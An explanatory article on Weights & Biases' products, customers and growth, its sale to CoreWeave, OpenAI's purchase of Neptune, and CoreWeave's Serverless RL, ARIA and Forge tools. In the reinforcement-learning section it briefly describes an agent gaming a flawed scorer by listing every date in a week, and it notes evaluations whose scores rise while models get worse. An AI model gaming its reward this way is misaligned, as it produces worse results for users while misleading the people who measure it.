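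Weave currently shows agent traces on one page and traces of decorated functions on another, and the two methods produce separate traces even within the same project. A team that decorates its search function and uses agent tracing for everything else may have to check both pages to understand one bad answer.

For live agents, the company now recommends Signals, ready-made scorers that check successful traces for poor quality and failed ones for causes of error. By July 2026 it was calling its custom monitors from 2025 "the previous approach". Signals are quicker to set up because users don't have to write instructions for a judge, though teams can still create their own for problems specific to their application.

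Agents put more sensitive material into Weave's traces, which may include the documents an agent opened and the results of every tool it used. In June 2026 Weights & Biases began letting administrators set how long Weave keeps traces before deleting them. On 6 August the company fixed a critical security bug that could have allowed abuse of the Weave API.

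## Whom the company sold to, before and after CoreWeave

Weights & Biases sold its training tools to foundation-model builders. It also used their names to sell other products to everyone else.

Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, said in an August 2023 press release from Weights & Biases that OpenAI was the company's first customer and used W&B to train its models. The release announced W&B Prompts and a $50 million investment that valued Weights & Biases at $1.25 billion, but Welinder didn't mention Prompts in his endorsement.

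Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman led the investment. They said the company had established itself by helping developers supervise training and was now expanding "from training to prompting". Both had trained their own models and, according to Biewald, had long used W&B.

A Weights & Biases sales page for prompt engineering and other language-model work also relied on praise from model builders. Welinder said OpenAI used W&B for "pretty much all" of its model training. Ellie Evans, a product manager at Cohere, said W&B let her company examine all its candidate models at once and work out which would suit each customer. Her praise is more relevant to application developers, who also have to choose between models. But of the three customers quoted, only Adam McCabe described using Prompts.

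When Weights & Biases launched Weave in April 2024, it argued that its experience with model builders was relevant to application developers because building an application, like building a model, depends on repeated experiments. "We built the tools that helped bring LLMs into the world," Shawn Lewis said. Having OpenAI as a customer is good evidence that W&B can handle demanding experiments, but weaker evidence that Weave can help a small team find out why its chatbot gives wrong answers.

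By December 2024, Weights & Biases could quote a customer who used Weave. Mike Maloney, a co-founder of Neuralift AI, said in the Weights & Biases release that Weave had helped his company compare model providers and decide whether to switch. He was only one customer, and the seller had chosen him, but his endorsement was the more useful one for a developer considering Weave.

### A small market and a larger one

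In 2023, Van Pelt predicted that the number of companies training foundation models wouldn't grow substantially, which gave W&B a reason to sell to application developers. A supplier with about thirty large customers and few new ones coming can grow mainly by selling more to each. Those customers also have engineers who could write a replacement, or enough money to buy a competitor. Application developers may each spend less, but there are many more of them.

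Van Pelt expected the largest models to remain important. He told Software Engineering Daily that developers could use them to evaluate smaller ones or generate training data for them. He also valued the range of W&B's customers, in fields including agriculture, medicine and cars. A manufacturer might never train a foundation model but could fine-tune an open one or build an application on it.

The publicity figures below give some idea of Weights & Biases' growth. The company published those for 2023 and 2024, and CoreWeave (2025) published those for March 2025 when it announced the purchase.

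| Date | Users | Organisations | Foundation-model builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Over 700,000 | Not given | "Virtually all" the major ones |
| April 2024 | Not given | 1,000 companies | Over 30 |
| December 2024 | Not given | Over 1,300 | More than 30 |
| March 2025 | Over 1 million | Over 1,400 | More than 30 |

The number of organisations rose by about 40% between April 2024 and March 2025, while the number of model builders stayed at "more than 30". This loosely fits Van Pelt's prediction, but "more than 30" could mean 31 or 39, and the company may have reused the phrase. It also changed its wording from "companies" to "organizations", which could include universities and public bodies, so some of the growth may come from a change in who was counted.

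None of these figures is a count of paying customers. W&B has a free tier, and a million users across 1,400 organisations would average more than 700 each, so many users probably work or study elsewhere. The company had 100,000 users when it raised money in 2021. Much of the rise to 700,000 probably came before Prompts, which had been available for less than four months by August 2023.

The figures also don't show how many customers use Weave or how much revenue it brings in. A laboratory that only tracks training runs and a software company that only uses Weave each count as one organisation, so these totals don't show whether the move to application developers worked.

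### W&B Models and Weave

Weights & Biases eventually divided its main products by type of buyer. A company profile on Risk.net describes W&B Models as the product for foundation-model builders and other enterprises that train, fine-tune and deploy models, and Weave as the product for software developers.

W&B Models was largely a new name for established tools, including experiment tracking and Sweeps. The division between product groups was never exact, and two menus on the company's sales page place some tools in different groups. One lists Registry, where teams publish finished models and datasets, under Models, and the other lists it under a shared group called Core. Either placement makes sense, since a team may train a model and then build an application on it.

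CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* divides the range more finely. It assigns pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to W&B Models and later training to W&B Training. W&B Inference runs finished models, and Weave evaluates and monitors agents. CoreWeave could now sell a customer both the tools for each stage and the computers to do the work.

### The sale to CoreWeave

CoreWeave runs data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. The August 2023 press release already named it and its competitor Lambda among the infrastructure providers that had integrated W&B's software.

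CoreWeave announced the purchase on 4 March 2025, listed its own shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange later that month, and completed the deal on 5 May. The summary above its March announcement put the price at about $1.7 billion, although the announcement itself gave no figure. The annual report gives a much lower total:

| What CoreWeave paid | Value in millions |
|---|---|
| Cash | $96 |
| CoreWeave shares, some of them restricted | $929 |
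| Replacement stock awards for staff | $4 |
| Total | $1,029 |

The difference matters in judging how W&B's investors did. A price of $1.7 billion would be 36% above the 2023 valuation, whereas $1.03 billion is about 18% below it. The notes to CoreWeave's accounts include neither the higher figure nor an explanation of the gap. They list $123 million of stock-based pay connected with the deal, of which $33 million is already in the purchase price. Adding the other $90 million brings the total to only about $1.12 billion.

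The accounts also suggest that CoreWeave paid far more for what the two companies might build together than for W&B's existing customers. It valued W&B's technology at $162 million and its customer relationships at $36 million. Another $793 million was goodwill, the part of a purchase price left after the buyer has valued everything it can identify separately. CoreWeave attributed the goodwill mainly to W&B's staff and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' technology.

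W&B's sales remain undisclosed. CoreWeave, which had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025, called W&B's results "not material" to its own accounts. When CoreWeave bought W&B, it took on $25 million of deferred revenue, which is money W&B had billed for services it still owed. If every customer paid a year in advance and renewals fell evenly through the year, that balance would imply annual sales of about $50 million. This is a rough guess, since actual sales would be higher if some customers paid monthly and lower if some paid for several years at once.

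### OpenAI buys a rival tracker

On 3 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to buy Neptune, a competitor of W&B also founded in 2017. Neptune had worked with OpenAI on tools for comparing thousands of training runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, planned to integrate them "deep into our training stack".

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), OpenAI had used Neptune's product for more than a year and would pay for the company in stock. Bloomberg repeated a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the price was below $400 million. Neptune, which had 60 staff, did not disclose the terms.

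OpenAI's purchase of a rival tracker weakened W&B's best-known endorsement. Welinder had said that OpenAI used W&B for nearly all its training, but by late 2024 OpenAI was also using the rival it later bought. OpenAI's announcement of the purchase didn't mention W&B, and a large laboratory can use both trackers. But future OpenAI teams will have an in-house tracker built for the way OpenAI works.

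The deal also left Neptune's other customers needing a new supplier. In *We are joining OpenAI*, Neptune's founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), said the company would wind down its services to outside customers within months. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* gives 6 March 2026 as the end date of the hosted service, after which customers could no longer log in or export their data. Weights & Biases began a migration guide on the day of the announcement and offered help from its engineers in moving old experiments.

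Weights & Biases' *How to migrate from Neptune ai to Weights and Biases Experiment Tracking* also presents CoreWeave's ownership as a reason to switch. It calls CoreWeave "an established public company" and promises long-term support without the risk of a shutdown. This is too strong, because CoreWeave had been public for less than nine months when OpenAI announced the Neptune deal, it lost $1.2 billion in 2025, and public companies close products too. A better argument is that OpenAI wanted Neptune for its own researchers, while CoreWeave has a good reason to keep W&B open to outsiders, who might also rent CoreWeave's computers.

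W&B had competition for Neptune's customers. In *What Neptune Got Right (And How to Keep It)*, Baviskar (2026) reported that customers of Trainy, which builds infrastructure for GPU clusters, cared most about a tracker that stayed fast with thousands of runs. He wrote that none of the alternatives they evaluated matched Neptune, so Trainy built its own tracker, Pluto. Baviskar was advertising Pluto, but speed is a reasonable thing to test before switching. W&B advertised on its page for Neptune customers that leading laboratories used its product for hundreds of thousands of experiments. Nobody appears to have published how many Neptune customers chose W&B, so the deal's effect on W&B's sales is unknown.

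### Products that need computing power

CoreWeave had its own reason to want a software business. The CTO Advisor's *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (2026) argues that a company whose main advantage is access to scarce GPUs will struggle once they are no longer scarce. It compares such companies to Rackspace, an older hosting business that couldn't set itself apart from the biggest cloud providers despite long relationships with large customers. The organiser of an event where CoreWeave presented had subsidised the writer's travel. CoreWeave's contracts should protect it until they end. They last about five years on average, and committed customers supplied 98% of its 2025 revenue.

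CoreWeave and Weights & Biases launched their first joint products on 18 June 2025, six weeks after the purchase. BigDATAwire's *CoreWeave and Weights & Biases Launch Integrated Tools for Scalable AI Development* (2025) describes them as the first to use CoreWeave's cloud services to power W&B. They included W&B Inference, which charges by the token to run open models for developers who don't want to manage the machines.

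W&B Inference changed what the company could earn from a Weave user. A team that has built a support chatbot on an OpenAI model pays OpenAI for the answers and W&B, at most, for recording and testing them. If the team moves the chatbot to an open model on W&B Inference, CoreWeave earns money from the answers too. The team may also benefit if its tests in Weave show that the open model is good enough and costs less.

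In September 2025 CoreWeave bought OpenPipe, a company that trained agents by reinforcement learning. A few weeks later CoreWeave launched Serverless RL, which it called the first publicly available service to manage the whole reinforcement learning process. It advertised that customers needed only a W&B account and an API key to start.

The rewards in reinforcement learning come from a scorer, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. A team that has written a scorer for Weave has therefore already done part of the work of setting up training. But the scorer has to be much better for training than for ordinary evaluation, because a flaw in it will make the agent worse as well as the score misleading. For example, if the scorer rewards any reply containing the right delivery date, the agent may learn to list every date in the week.

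Teams often train agents in simulated environments, such as an imitation of a shop's ordering system, but these are expensive to build. In March 2026 CoreWeave added a way for agents to learn from ongoing real work instead. According to CoreWeave's own figures, announced on Business Wire, training was 1.4 times faster than on clusters that customers managed themselves and cost up to 40% less.

### ARIA and Forge

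On 29 June 2026, CoreWeave launched ARIA, an AI research agent that reads the records of past experiments and recommends improvements. SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases* (2026) reports that ARIA can work through thousands of runs in minutes and that CoreWeave built it with Weave.

Weights & Biases' *CoreWeave ARIA* explains that ARIA can also form a hypothesis, design an experiment, start the runs through W&B Launch and compare the results with a baseline. In the spam example, ARIA might detect that run C's loss was still falling and train the model for longer. If it tries hundreds of settings on the same 1,000 emails, some will score well by luck, so the team should test the best one on new emails.

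Some of these tools are meant for coding agents to use. In May 2026 CoreWeave released W&B Skills, which teaches general-purpose coding agents to use Weights & Biases software, and a server through which those agents can fetch data and run experiments. A software developer who has never learned to read a loss curve could ask an agent to do it. That makes the old division between researchers and ordinary developers less important, though someone still has to judge whether the agent's experiment was worth running.

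In autumn 2026 CoreWeave brought most of this together under the name Forge. Faye (2026), in *CoreWeave Forge speeds up the AI improvement loop*, lists the loop's stages as run, observe, curate, improve and evaluate, after which the team starts again. For example, if a support agent gives the wrong delivery date whenever a customer has two orders, the team runs the agent, observes the mistake in its traces, and curates a set of those conversations with corrected answers. It improves the model by training it on them, then evaluates the old and new versions on conversations not used to train either.

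Forge gives developers who started with prompts a reason to train a model, the reverse of the expansion from training to prompting that Gross and Friedman saw at W&B in 2023. It also offers distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so a team can replace an expensive model with a cheaper one for a narrow task.

Susanne Seitinger, CoreWeave's vice-president of product marketing, said that teams that learn faster will also ship faster. Speed helps only if the tests are sound. The CTO Advisor describes experiments in which evaluation scores rose while the model got worse. A team relying on such a test would make its agent worse each time it went through Forge's loop.

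Forge also leaves Weave's future as a brand uncertain. CoreWeave's (2026) Forge menu includes W&B Models, Serverless RL and ARIA but not Weave. Its agent development section lists Agent Lens, a preview product that uses agent traces to find and fix problems, which is similar to what Weave does. The menu alone doesn't show whether Agent Lens will replace Weave or be built on it.

### Can a cloud company own a neutral tool?

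Before the sale to CoreWeave, W&B had no cloud of its own. Its 2023 press release named Microsoft, Amazon and Google as partners, and a customer could change cloud provider and keep its experiment records in W&B. After the sale, a customer renting from Amazon was keeping those records with the owner of a rival cloud. The customer might reasonably worry that W&B would begin to work less well on other clouds, or that CoreWeave's salespeople would look at how much training it did.

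CoreWeave has answered the first worry repeatedly. When it announced the purchase, it promised that customers could keep running their work on their own machines or with any provider. When the deal closed, CoreWeave (2025) extended the promise to any foundation model, framework or protocol. Jean English, its chief marketing officer, said in an interview reported in Faye's *CoreWeave makes the case for an open, full-stack AI cloud* (2026) that Forge should also be open to "different models, different frameworks, different clouds".

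Moor Insights & Strategy's *CoreWeave ARIA Points Coding Agents Toward an Autonomous Research Loop* (2026) offers some outside support for this. It praises W&B for staying "multi-cloud" after the purchase. The analyst had met the W&B team at Google's cloud conference, so W&B was still looking for customers among users of a competing cloud a year after the sale.

CoreWeave can keep its promise and still favour its own cloud. In its annual report, it advertises the ability to connect infrastructure faults with changes in a model's performance. If a training run slows down, for instance, W&B can help show that a failing machine was responsible. CoreWeave can offer this most easily for machines it operates. W&B Inference and Serverless RL favour its cloud more directly, because customers who use them are renting CoreWeave's computers. A team on Google's cloud can still track its runs and trace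 its agents with W&B, but it moves some of its spending to CoreWeave whenever it adopts one of the newer managed services.
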